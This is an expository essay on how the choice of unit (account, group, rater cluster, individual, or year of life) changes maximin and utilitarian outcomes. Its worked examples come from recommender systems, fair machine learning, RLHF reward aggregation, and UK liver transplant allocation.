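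Cheng and colleagues tested the system on viewing records from 13,714 smart-TV accounts, scoring it by how near the top of its recommendations the next choice appeared. For educational programmes, it scored 52.1, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier method. For films and drama, it scored 67.9, compared with 66.3. These gains suggest that separating the patterns is useful, but they do not show that the system counts people correctly. The paper gives the estimated number of viewers for a few accounts but does not compare these estimates with the true numbers. The system might well count one person who watches football on Saturdays and cookery on weekday evenings as two people.

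The system also treats the account as one party. It averages those viewers' patterns, giving each the same weight, to predict the next choice on the account. The account gets one list of recommendations and one accuracy score, so the system can detect a viewer and still serve them badly without anyone noticing.

Averaging can also make a shared account look like a newcomer. If two people with the opposite tastes described earlier share an account, their average values for the three songs are 5.5, 2 and 5.5, the same values the service assumes for a new user. A strict guarantee for songs would then send them the song that neither of them much likes. This is an inference from the model, and it depends on how the platform estimates tastes. Greenwood and colleagues' preprint recommender used an author's closest earlier paper instead of the average of all their earlier papers, and a service that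 did the same would give the account high values for both the first and the third song.

Platforms usually have little history to base recommendations on when a new user joins. When one member of a shared account replaces another, the platform has a long history, but it consists of someone else's choices.

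## Protecting the worst-off group in prediction and in preference training

Average performance can hide the people a recommender serves badly, and the same is true of any model that makes predictions about people. A bank's model may predict quite accurately overall whether applicants will repay a loan, yet make most of its mistakes about one ethnic group. Language models have a similar problem because companies train them on the judgements of many people who disagree. Researchers in both fields have responded with maximin rules, which treat each group as one party and aim to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible.

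### Minimising the largest group error

Many fairness methods require a model to have the same error rate for every group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (*Minimax Group Fairness*, 2021) object that a model can meet this requirement by getting worse for the groups it already predicts well. Suppose no model can get one group's error rate below 30%, but another group's could be 10%. Equality then requires a rate of at least 30% for both, which helps neither group. Adding errors this way is hard to defend when the model predicts which children are at risk of abuse and most of the families are disadvantaged.

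Diana and colleagues instead choose the model h that minimises

max(ε₁(h), ε₂(h), …, ε_K(h)),

where ε_k(h) is the average error for the members of group k. This is the maximin rule turned upside down, because errors are bad. No group does worse under the resulting model than it would under any model that equalises the groups' errors.

The training program finds this model by alternately fitting a model and reweighting the groups. It first weights each group by its share of the data and fits the model with the lowest weighted error, as in ordinary training. It then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × ε_k), where η sets the step size, so the group with the highest error gains the most weight. The program repeats these steps for many rounds, keeps every model it has fitted, and picks one at random for each prediction.

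Suppose a simple model has to give everybody the same estimate. The correct value is 0 for group A, which has 80% of the people, and 1 for group B, which has 20%. The error is the squared distance from the correct value, and η is 1.

| Round | Group B's share of the weight | Estimate | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
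| 3 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The estimate approaches 0.5, where both groups have an error of 0.25. The average error per person rises from 0.16 to 0.25, because the large group's total error rises by more than the small group's falls. A designer who finds that increase too large can use a second version of the method, which caps every group's error and minimises the average error within that cap. With a cap of 0.36, the best estimate is 0.4 and the average error is 0.20.

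The kind of error matters too. If a designer compares only the groups' false-alarm rates, a model that never raises an alarm gets a perfect result for every group.

In this rule's list each group has one entry, whatever its size, and the within-unit summary is the mean error of its members. (This is a reading of the formula, since Diana and colleagues do not present the group as a moral unit.)

### Badly-off people in well-off groups

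Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that such a rule can leave out the people maximin is supposed to protect. If the worst-off individuals belong to a group with many well-off members, that group's average can be high enough that the rule prioritizes a different group.

Suppose group 1 has four members with welfare levels of 2, 10, 10 and 10, and group 2 has four members who are all at 6. The means are 8 and 6, so group 2 is the worst-off group, although the worst-off person is in group 1. An agency can fund only one of two programmes. Programme P raises the person at 2 to 6, and programme Q raises everyone in group 2 from 6 to 7. Both add 4 to total welfare, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare person by person is indifferent between them.

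| Groups before the programme | Lowest group mean under P | Lowest group mean under Q | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10, 10, 10 and 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 7 | Q |
| 2, 6, 6, 6 and 10, 10, 10, 6 | 6 | 5.75 | P |
| Eight groups of one person | 6 | 2 | P |

In the second row, the three people at 10 have swapped groups with three of the people at 6. Each programme still has the same effect on each person, but the rule now selects P. If the groups are neighbourhoods, moving a boundary would be enough to change which programme the agency chooses.

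The last row is ordinary maximin for individual people. Salem, Tate and Eidenbenz (2024), in *Expected Maximin Fairness in Max-Cut and other Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, likewise note that their group definitions become individual ones when every group has a single member.

Hertweck and colleagues think the mistake comes from taking a theory about individuals and replacing the word "individual" with "group". Theories of distributive justice usually describe how benefits should be spread among individuals. No real system achieves the ideal spread, so some people will get less than they should. They see comparing groups as a second test, which checks whether these shortfalls fall mostly on one kind of person. A system can pass this test and still fail to spread benefits among individuals as the theory requires.

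Rawls illustrated his difference principle with the average expectations of social classes, and spoke of a "representative man" who is worst off. So a defender of group maximin can cite Rawls, although later philosophers have mostly discussed the principle without reference to social classes.

### Reasons to keep the groups

One reason to compare groups is that a list of individual wages cannot show discrimination. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six workers who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Three belong to group A and three to a marginalised group B, and the groups are about equal in talent and motivation. In one version the groups alternate up the pay scale, while in the other the members of B earn the three lowest wages. Maximin, leximin and any other rule that satisfies anonymity between persons rank the two versions equally because the six wages are the same. Yet the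 second version looks much more like the result of unequal opportunities.

This is a good reason to look at groups as well as individuals, but not to replace individuals with group means. Hertweck and colleagues, who keep both, would measure maximin by the average utility of the worst-off 5% of individuals. To check for structural injustice, they suggest asking whether members of each group are equally likely to be in that 5%, or whether the worst-off 5% within each group do equally well. The paper acknowledges that these tests share a weakness with equal error rates, because a system could pass the second by harming the worst-off members of the better-off group.

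A more practical reason to protect groups rather than individuals is that individual outcomes are too noisy. A borrower either repays or doesn't, so a yes-or-no prediction about that borrower is either right or wrong. Any model that makes even one mistake has a worst individual error of 100%, so applying maximin to individuals ranks nearly all models equally. Diaz found the same kind of tie among search engines. Hertweck and colleagues use the worst-off 5% because the single worst-off individual could be an outlier.

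Averaging reduces the noise only if the group is large enough. If a model's true error rate for a group is 20%, the rate in a sample of 100 members will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in a sample of 10,000. Diana and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, in which the reliability of the worst-group error depends largely on the size of the smallest group. Designers who choose larger groups therefore get more reliable averages, but those averages are more likely to hide somebody at 2 among people at 10.

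Overlapping groups can help. The method of Diana and colleagues can protect women, Black applicants and Black women at once, whereas training a separate model for each group cannot. Adding a group never raises the lowest group mean, and it may reveal a problem that was hidden in the broader groups' means. If every set of people counted as a group, including sets of one, the worst-off group would be the worst-off person. A Black woman now belongs to three groups, but this doesn't matter because duplicates don't affect maximin. However, narrower groups have fewer members, so noise becomes a problem again.

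### Totals, averages and lotteries

Group maximin also depends on whether a group's score is its total or its average. Salem and colleagues define both versions. A utilitarian who considers a fixed population as a whole can use either, but in maximin between groups of different sizes, the choice can change which group gets priority.

Suppose 100 people have a welfare level of 3 each and another 10 have 8 each. The groups' totals are 300 and 80, so maximin over totals favours the small group, even though its members are much better off. Maximin over averages favours the large group. When the totals count errors instead of welfare, the bias favours the large group. If a model makes mistakes on 5% of a group of 10,000 and 40% of a group of 100, the totals are 500 and 40, so a rule that minimises the largest total prioritises the group that already has accurate predictions.

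Salem and colleagues also compare single decisions with lotteries. Suppose a government can build one clinic and must choose between two towns. If it picks a town, the other gets nothing, so the minimum is 0. If it tosses a coin, each town has an expected value of half a clinic. The best lottery is never worse than the best single decision for the group with the lowest expected value, because always making the same decision is itself a lottery. But after the coin toss, one town still has no clinic. The random choice among models in minimax training is more defensible because a group usually receives many predictions, so the luck can average out.

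### The worst-off fraction

Sometimes a designer doesn't know who belongs to which group, because the law forbids collecting that information or people prefer not to give it. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies a rule that needs only a lower limit on group size. If every group that matters contains at least 20% of the cases, the rule minimises the average loss of the 20% of cases with the highest losses. This limits every such group's average loss, because no group that large can have a higher average loss than those cases.

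In the earlier example, if a rule ranks programmes by the average for the worst-off quarter of the eight people, programme P comes out ahead of Q by 6 to 4.5. If the rule uses the worst-off half, P is still ahead, by 6 to 5.75. Moving the boundary between the groups has no effect because the rule doesn't use it. The formula is the conditional value at risk that Seputis and colleagues used for recommendations, applied here to individual cases instead of group averages. The size of the fraction still matters, because P and Q tie if it includes all eight people.

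Li and colleagues describe a way to estimate a group's size without learning who belongs to it. Each participant tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they give their gender truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. The second toss alone makes a quarter of all answers "female", and the truthful answers add half the true share of women. If 35% of the answers are "female", about 20% of the participants are women, but no single answer proves that participant's gender.

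The rule is sensitive to bad data. The cases with the highest losses may include incorrect records, such as a repaid loan marked unpaid, and training then concentrates on fitting those mistakes. If the fraction is small, the program also learns from few cases at a time, which may make the model worse overall.

Other methods usually give more weight to cases with higher losses. Li and colleagues instead weight each case by how much learning from it would help the worst-off fraction. A further version of their method tries to identify and remove outliers. This may well be necessary, but a person with very unusual circumstances can look like a recording error, and a filter that removes them leaves them out of the count entirely. Each entry is also a case rather than a person, so a borrower with five loans has five entries.

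Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, show that rules for named groups and rules for the worst-off fraction are both special cases of a framework in which the designer prepares for the least favourable distribution in a permitted set. With named groups, that distribution puts all the weight on one group, while with a worst-off fraction it can put weight on any cases, up to a maximum for each. Choosing the unit therefore means choosing which distributions to guard against.

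### How many comparisons become one reward

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, companies train it further using human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two answers to the same request, and a paid rater picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score each answer in a way that predicts the raters' choices. The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, without letting its behaviour change too much.

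The usual formula says that a rater will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If raters choose the first answer 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.85.

These scores don't show who disagreed. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one truth. The scores are the same whether 70% of raters always want a blunt answer and 30% never do, or every rater is undecided and picks the blunt answer seven times in ten. Many developers also replace the individual verdicts on each pair of answers with the majority verdict, so a majority of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%.

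Halpern and colleagues report that when there are more than two answers, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that tends to favour answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

It is also sensitive to duplicate answers. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A wins. But suppose the answers also include a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, an average of 70%. B now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models easily produce such paraphrases, so Procaccia and his co-authors propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours.

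### Raters who supply more comparisons

Pooling raters' comparisons also gives more weight to raters who supply more of them. Suppose one rater makes 600 comparisons between formal and casual answers and always prefers the formal one, while two others make 200 each and always prefer the casual one. The formal answers win 60% of the pooled comparisons, although two of the three raters prefer casual ones. Dividing the weight of each comparison by the number its rater supplied would give each rater equal weight, and the casual answers would then win by two to one.

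Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a more general result. They assume that a weighted sum of an answer's features describes each rater's preferences, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same average effect as drawing a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. A rater's chance of being drawn is their share of the comparisons on that question.

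Pooled training therefore counts each comparison as one unit, so a rater who works quickly or takes extra shifts gains influence over how the model behaves. This resembles the platform that counted accounts, except that raters can gain this influence without cheating.

### Clusters of raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an early alternative to a single reward. They prove that a model trained on one reward must fall short of what would be best for a group of raters, and that the minimum shortfall is larger when the group is small and its tastes are distinctive. Their method therefore learns several rewards:

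1. The designer chooses the number of clusters.
2. The program assigns each rater to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It refits each reward model on the comparisons from its own raters, and repeats these assignments until they settle.
4. It finds the cluster whose reward is lowest under the current language model, trains the language model to raise that reward, and repeats the search.

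The last step resembles minimax training for prediction, except that each update uses only the worst-off cluster.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

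Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, judged by each group's tastes. For one pair of groups, the model trained with their method won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Models trained with a single reward won 56% and 52% when the reward was learned from an equal mix of the two groups, and 55% and 45% when the mix was ten to one. With only 50 requests in the test, the difference between 60% and 52% could easily be chance, but the new method did better than the equal mix for both groups in all three pairs.

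*MPO* (2025) later criticised the method's practicality, describing training with several competing rewards as unstable and computationally intensive. It presents a way to combine preferences that requires less computation.

Another problem is that Chakraborty and colleagues cite an egalitarian principle about the minimum utility of all *individuals*, but their formula takes the minimum over clusters. The number of clusters can then determine who counts as worst off. Suppose there are ten raters and three candidate models, and the numbers measure how well each model serves each kind of rater.

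| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six raters who want short answers | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Three raters who want detail | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| One rater who needs plain language | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean with one cluster | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Lowest mean with two clusters | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Lowest mean with three clusters | 3 | 1 | 5 |

With one cluster, the rule picks model A. Suppose that with two clusters, the program groups the three raters who want detail with the one who needs plain language. That cluster's average for model B is 5.5, which is high enough for the rule to pick B, even though B serves the rater who needs plain language worst of all. That rater has a separate entry only with three clusters, and the rule then picks model C.

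The main experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues used two groups and two clusters, so they do not show what happens when the designer chooses the wrong number of clusters. There may be no right number for real raters, since tastes can vary gradually.

The clusters' rewards are also hard to compare, because the raters' choices determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one cluster's reward model would change none of its predictions, but it would raise that cluster's reward by 5 and might make another cluster the worst off. A designer who uses maximin therefore has to set a common zero point and scale, perhaps by measuring each cluster's gain over the original model. The household food recommender had a similar problem when one member's scores were too high.

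Halpern and colleagues describe a way to preserve disagreement among raters without assigning each one to a group. It fits a small set of reward functions so that, for any pair of answers, the share of rewards favouring one answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 30% of raters want a cautious answer, rewards with about 30% of the total weight should favour it too. The company can then offer several answers, let users choose among the models, or pick a model at random for each conversation. The approach doesn't by itself guarantee anything to the worst-off person.

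### Counting individual raters

A designer who wants to protect individual raters needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The utilitarian totals are equal, but a Nash or maximin rule ranks the first answer higher. If each rater makes only one comparison, an evenly split population produces the same data as one in which everyone is indifferent. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences vary.

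Wojtowicz and colleagues use individual preferences to set a floor under each person's welfare. They define a person's welfare as zero when the model chooses between answers at random, so a negative figure means the person would be better off with random choices. The planner maximises total welfare while keeping everyone at or above the floor. In effect, people who would otherwise fall below it get extra weight. A floor of zero can always be met, because random choices give everybody zero.

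They tested this on preferences they estimated for 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Some people had negative welfare under pooled training, and some did even when the planner maximised total welfare with equal weights. The floors removed these cases but lowered average welfare somewhat, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate without making others worse off. The same method can set floors for groups, but a group's floor applies to its members' combined welfare, so a group can meet its floor while one member is badly off, just as a household average can hide a badly-off member.

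*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also treats individuals as units, but at an earlier stage. Human judgements are expensive, so developers often let an AI system guess what a person would prefer, and these guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues decide whom to ask by maximising a sum of concave functions of each person's utility. Utility here means how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences. Their formula is in the same family as alpha-fairness, but it adds a constant and optionally gives extra weight to a group that the developer chooses.

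The main setting that gives extra priority to badly represented people uses α = 6 and a constant of 0.5. Suppose the data represent one person at a level of 0.9 and another at 0.6. A small improvement for the second person counts (1.4/1.1)⁶ times as much, or a little over four times. The program will therefore ask the second person a question rather than the first, even if the second person's answer would improve the data only a quarter as much.

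Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave a group far below its minimum acceptable level, even when the developer's budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. In their experiments, the method improved the data for the worst-represented 10% of individuals. When it used true labels for only 20% of comparisons and gave extra priority to badly represented individuals and to a chosen group, it closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on all the true labels. However, the individuals in these training experiments were written profiles with synthetic preferences. Accurate data about a person's preferences also do not guarantee that the finished model will serve that person well.

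### People who never rate an answer

All these methods draw their lists of affected parties from raters or from profiles that stand in for raters, but a language model's answers also affect many other people. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot how to evict a tenant quickly. A rater compares two possible answers, the landlord uses one of them, and the tenant may lose a home. The tenant is affected but is neither a rater nor a user, so even a perfect maximin rule for raters would leave the tenant out.

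A rater's choice also shows which answer the rater thinks is better, which is different from how the answer affects the rater's own life. A conscientious rater may well consider the tenant, but the tenant's interests then count only through the rater's opinion of them, which the tenant can't correct if it is wrong. Similarly, people who need plain language can't form a cluster if the company has hired none of them.

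*GTAlign* (2025), a training method for language model assistants, has a very different list of parties, the user and the language model. It maximises √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. This Nash rule gives the model the same standing as the user and still leaves out the tenant.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call everyone an AI system affects "stakeholders" and note that these people typically don't label its training data. They want stakeholders to have a say throughout development, from whether to build a system at all to how to collect its data and what to reward. Organisations could represent people who lack the expertise to take part themselves.

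They also recognise that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set those weights democratically. But someone would first have to decide who may sit on the council. Baum raised the same difficulty about the men who voted on whether women should vote.

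## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom: counting patients or years of life

A unit can also be smaller than a person. In the shared dinners example, giving each evening its own entry changed which dishes maximin selected. Transplant services face a similar choice. They can count each patient once, whatever the patient's age, or add up the extra time they expect a transplant to bring. The United Kingdom has mostly added up expected extra time since 20 March 2018, when NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches donated organs to patients, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme.

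There are too few livers for everyone who needs one. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues report in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) that 815 people were on the waiting list on 1 April 2023 and another 1,148 joined over the next twelve months. Only 45% of them received a transplant in that time.

### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018, each liver went to a transplant centre according to where the donor died, and the centre chose a patient, mainly by need. Since 2018, a computer has ranked individual patients across the country. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. The ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score, a patient's predicted survival with the liver on offer minus their predicted survival without a transplant. It uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests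 and tumour size, and six about the donor, so a patient's score differs from one liver to the next.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain that the two predictions come from two statistical models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. Both stop at five years. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the score as the difference between someone's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. However, published scores are in days, and they are close to the difference in average time survived. The formula therefore seems to be

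score = T₅ − W₅,

where T₅ is the average number of days that patients like this one live during the five years after a transplant, and W₅ is the average during five years without one. No score can exceed 1,826 days.

The two descriptions can give different results. Suppose a patient would die after one year without a transplant and after four years with one. Comparing the chances of being alive at five years shows no benefit, because the patient dies before then either way. Counting the extra days lived shows a benefit of three years.

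Offering the liver to the patient with the highest score is a utilitarian rule for days of life. If nobody gets the liver, the total expected over the next five years is the sum of everyone's W₅. Giving it to one patient replaces that patient's W₅ with T₅, so the total rises by exactly that patient's score. (This is an inference from the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant describes the score as a combination of need and usefulness.)

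The score applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria, and mainly to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer who are not in immediate danger. Patients with sudden liver failure come first, along with a few other groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who also need a new heart or lungs. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. Patients ranked by the score accepted 2,389 livers, so the score directly determined just over a third of the transplants.

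Some patients need a transplant because of unbearable symptoms, such as constant itching, rather than a high risk of dying soon. A score in days would give them little priority, so the scheme has a separate list for "variant syndromes". For each liver, the computer picks a list at random, with a 90% chance of the scored list and a 10% chance of the separate list, which ranks patients by waiting time. The 10% is based on these patients' share of registrations. The scheme therefore counts people to divide livers between the lists, even though it ranks patients on the scored list by days.

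### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose one liver would suit either of two patients, one aged 25 and the other aged 60.

| Expected years of life | 25-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| In the next five years, without a transplant | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| In the next five years, with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Gain within five years | 0.8 | 3 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 10 |

The 60-year-old gets the liver because their score is nearly four times as high. If the calculation covered the rest of each patient's life, the 25-year-old would have the higher score, by a factor of three. The five-year limit excludes 29.2 of the younger patient's 30 extra years and 7 of the older patient's 10.

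The sum therefore counts at most five years of each patient's future. It leaves out any years after that, as well as the 25 or 60 years the patient has already lived. Age affects the score only because it helps to predict survival within the five years.

The limit is partly practical, because when the scheme began there was not enough long-term data to support longer predictions, and a 30-year forecast would have to rely on patients who had their transplants decades ago. But the length of the window is still a choice. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* estimates the benefit of a liver transplant over three years. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* reviews several machine-learning models that predict death within 90 days. Within a 90-day window, the 25-year-old would gain almost nothing.

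Real age groups probably differ less than the invented pair. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with patients who did not. The average gain in survival was 4.93 years at ages 18–29, 6.43 at 30–49, 6.30 at 50–69 and 3.67 from age 70. These averages also stop at a fixed horizon, though one much longer than five years, so they may miss decades of life for the youngest patients. The two sets of patients may also have differed in ways other than treatment. Still, the figures suggest that adding a few years to the window would not necessarily put the youngest patients first.

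### How the scheme treats younger patients

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) examined how strongly the score itself favoured older people. They note that after the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, death rates evened out across the age range, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell.

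The researchers used the ages and blood results of patients the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. They used representative synthetic data for the score's other inputs, then compared patients aged 25–49 with those aged 60 or over.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
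|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a British measure of how severe liver disease is, based on blood tests. The two age groups were equally ill on this measure and on two others, but the older group's median allocation score was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the gap comes from the waiting-list prediction, in which older patients survive 598 fewer days without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days.

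The five-year limit is only part of the explanation. Most patients of any age survive most of the five years after a transplant, so the second prediction is similar for a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old, and the later years in which they would differ are not counted. But the older group is already well ahead because of the first prediction. This may reflect a real difference, since an older body may cope less well with a failing liver. It may also be partly an error. Attia and colleagues warn of biases in the waiting-list data, which could arise, for example, if doctors quickly gave transplants to the sickest young patients, removing them from the records of people who waited.

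A patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list. Some older patients could score high enough to probably receive an offer even with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise patients by age. However, the study modelled scores for one unit's patients and did not follow actual offers across the country.

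In the official monitoring data, the median age of new adult patients was 55 in the year before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since. The data therefore do not show that older people began to join the list in larger numbers. NHS Blood and Transplant also reports how many patients died or became too ill for a transplant after joining the list.

| Died or removed as too ill | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
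|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The ranges cover different yearly groups of patients. Allen and colleagues found a significant fall in waiting-list deaths over the first two years, but at least one yearly group since 2018 has done slightly worse than those before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted transplants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

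These figures include people who never received a liver. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges its scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list. If it counted only survival after a transplant, people who died waiting would not appear, and a service could improve its results by avoiding the sickest patients. Even this wider count leaves out people whom doctors never refer for a transplant.

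### The 2025 review

When NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme, seven patient organisations argued in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the five-year limit "underestimates the benefit for younger people". They asked the review to consider years gained beyond the limit, reconsider the weight given to age, and include quality of life. The score counts a day of illness the same as a day in good health. One patient, aged 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and become too ill to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa.

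PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. In September 2025 it responded to the review's draft recommendations. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft proposed a need-based score that included measures of quality of life, and said that age should not enter as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed extra points for patients whom the basic score would treat unfairly, an appeals process, and a tool for people to calculate their own scores.

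Ranking patients by need, meaning how badly off they are without a liver, would be a bigger change than extending the window, because the present score ranks them by how much a liver adds. It would not necessarily help younger patients. If the new score measured need by the existing waiting-list prediction, the older group, with 263 days, would still come before the younger group, with 861. If it used UKELD, the two groups would rank equally.

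By December 2025 the review was complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the study on age, would lead the work of implementing it. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as part of the current scheme, and no replacement formula appears to be public. Change may be slow. PSC Support complained that some adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

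### Lives, life-years or a fair share of life

People who disagree about age often disagree about what a transplant service should count. One view is that it should save as many lives as possible, so each patient counts once, according to whether they survive. An argument for this view is that a 60-year-old has as much reason as anyone to want to go on living, and has only one life to lose. Counting lives also avoids giving disabled or poor people less weight on the grounds that they tend to die earlier. But a transplant only postpones death, so a service that counts lives must choose a date on which to check who is still alive. An early date favours patients who are close to death now.

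A second view is that a service should save as many years as possible. If saving a life means extending it, 30 more years seem worth more than 10. The two views can conflict even when age is not the issue. Suppose surgeons can split a liver between two patients who would gain eight years each, or give it whole to one who would gain 25. Splitting it saves more lives but adds only 16 years in total. UK policy requires surgeons to split a suitable liver if part of it can help a waiting child, even when an adult needs the whole organ.

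Adding up years invites Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, because thirty people who gain a year each count the same as one person who gains thirty. It also assumes that a year is worth the same to everyone. (Researchers have put similar trade-offs between deaths and life-years to language models.)

The third view, which philosophers often call the fair innings argument, favours those who have had the fewest years, on the grounds that everyone should have a chance to reach a reasonable age before others get more. In the invented pair, it gives the same result as counting lifetime gains. The results would differ if the 25-year-old had another illness and would gain only eight years, because counting years would then favour the 60-year-old, who gains ten, while the fair innings argument would still favour the 25-year-old.

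American kidney allocation is a more realistic case. *Fixing a Mismatch* describes a 27-year-old with diabetes who has had two failed transplants and eight years of dialysis. This patient gets the same American score for expected survival after a transplant as a 64-year-old who needs a first transplant and has not started dialysis. The older patient may even come first if they have waited longer, although the younger one stands to lose more years of life. The American system does give children under ten some priority. According to *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*, they get one extra point, equal to a year on the waiting list, though this is partly because they have special needs.

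### Worst off now, or worst off over a whole life

Maximin and prioritarian rules do not determine whether the worse-off patient is the one who is sicker now or the one who will have had the shorter life. To compare the answers, suppose the 25-year-old would live 5 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, and the 60-year-old would live 1.5 more years without a transplant and 11.5 with one. In each pair of numbers below, the 25-year-old's comes first.

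| What each patient's entry records | Liver to the 25-year-old | Liver to the 60-year-old | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five | 4.4 and 1.2 | 3.6 and 4.2 | 60-year-old gets it | 60-year-old gets it |
| All years still to come | 35 and 1.5 | 5 and 11.5 | 25-year-old gets it | 60-year-old gets it |
| Age at death | 60 and 61.5 | 30 and 71.5 | 25-year-old gets it | 25-year-old gets it |

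The utilitarian rule and maximin both favour the 60-year-old in the first row and the 25-year-old in the last. They disagree only in the middle row, which includes the whole future but not the past. A prioritarian who uses square roots agrees with the utilitarian in every row. The Nash rule, which gives more priority to the worse off, agrees with maximin in the middle row, by 57.5 to 52.5. So in this example, the stretch of life the entry covers matters at least as much as the choice between rules.

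One argument for allocating livers by present need is that we treat other urgent needs this way. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient in the most pain, regardless of who had the happier childhood. Sixty good years do not make dying less frightening or help treat a failing liver. Doctors can also predict fairly well who will soon die without a transplant, as the British Liver Trust points out, but survival after a transplant is much harder to predict. The UK scheme already puts present need first in cases of sudden liver failure, placing those patients ahead of everyone ranked by the score.

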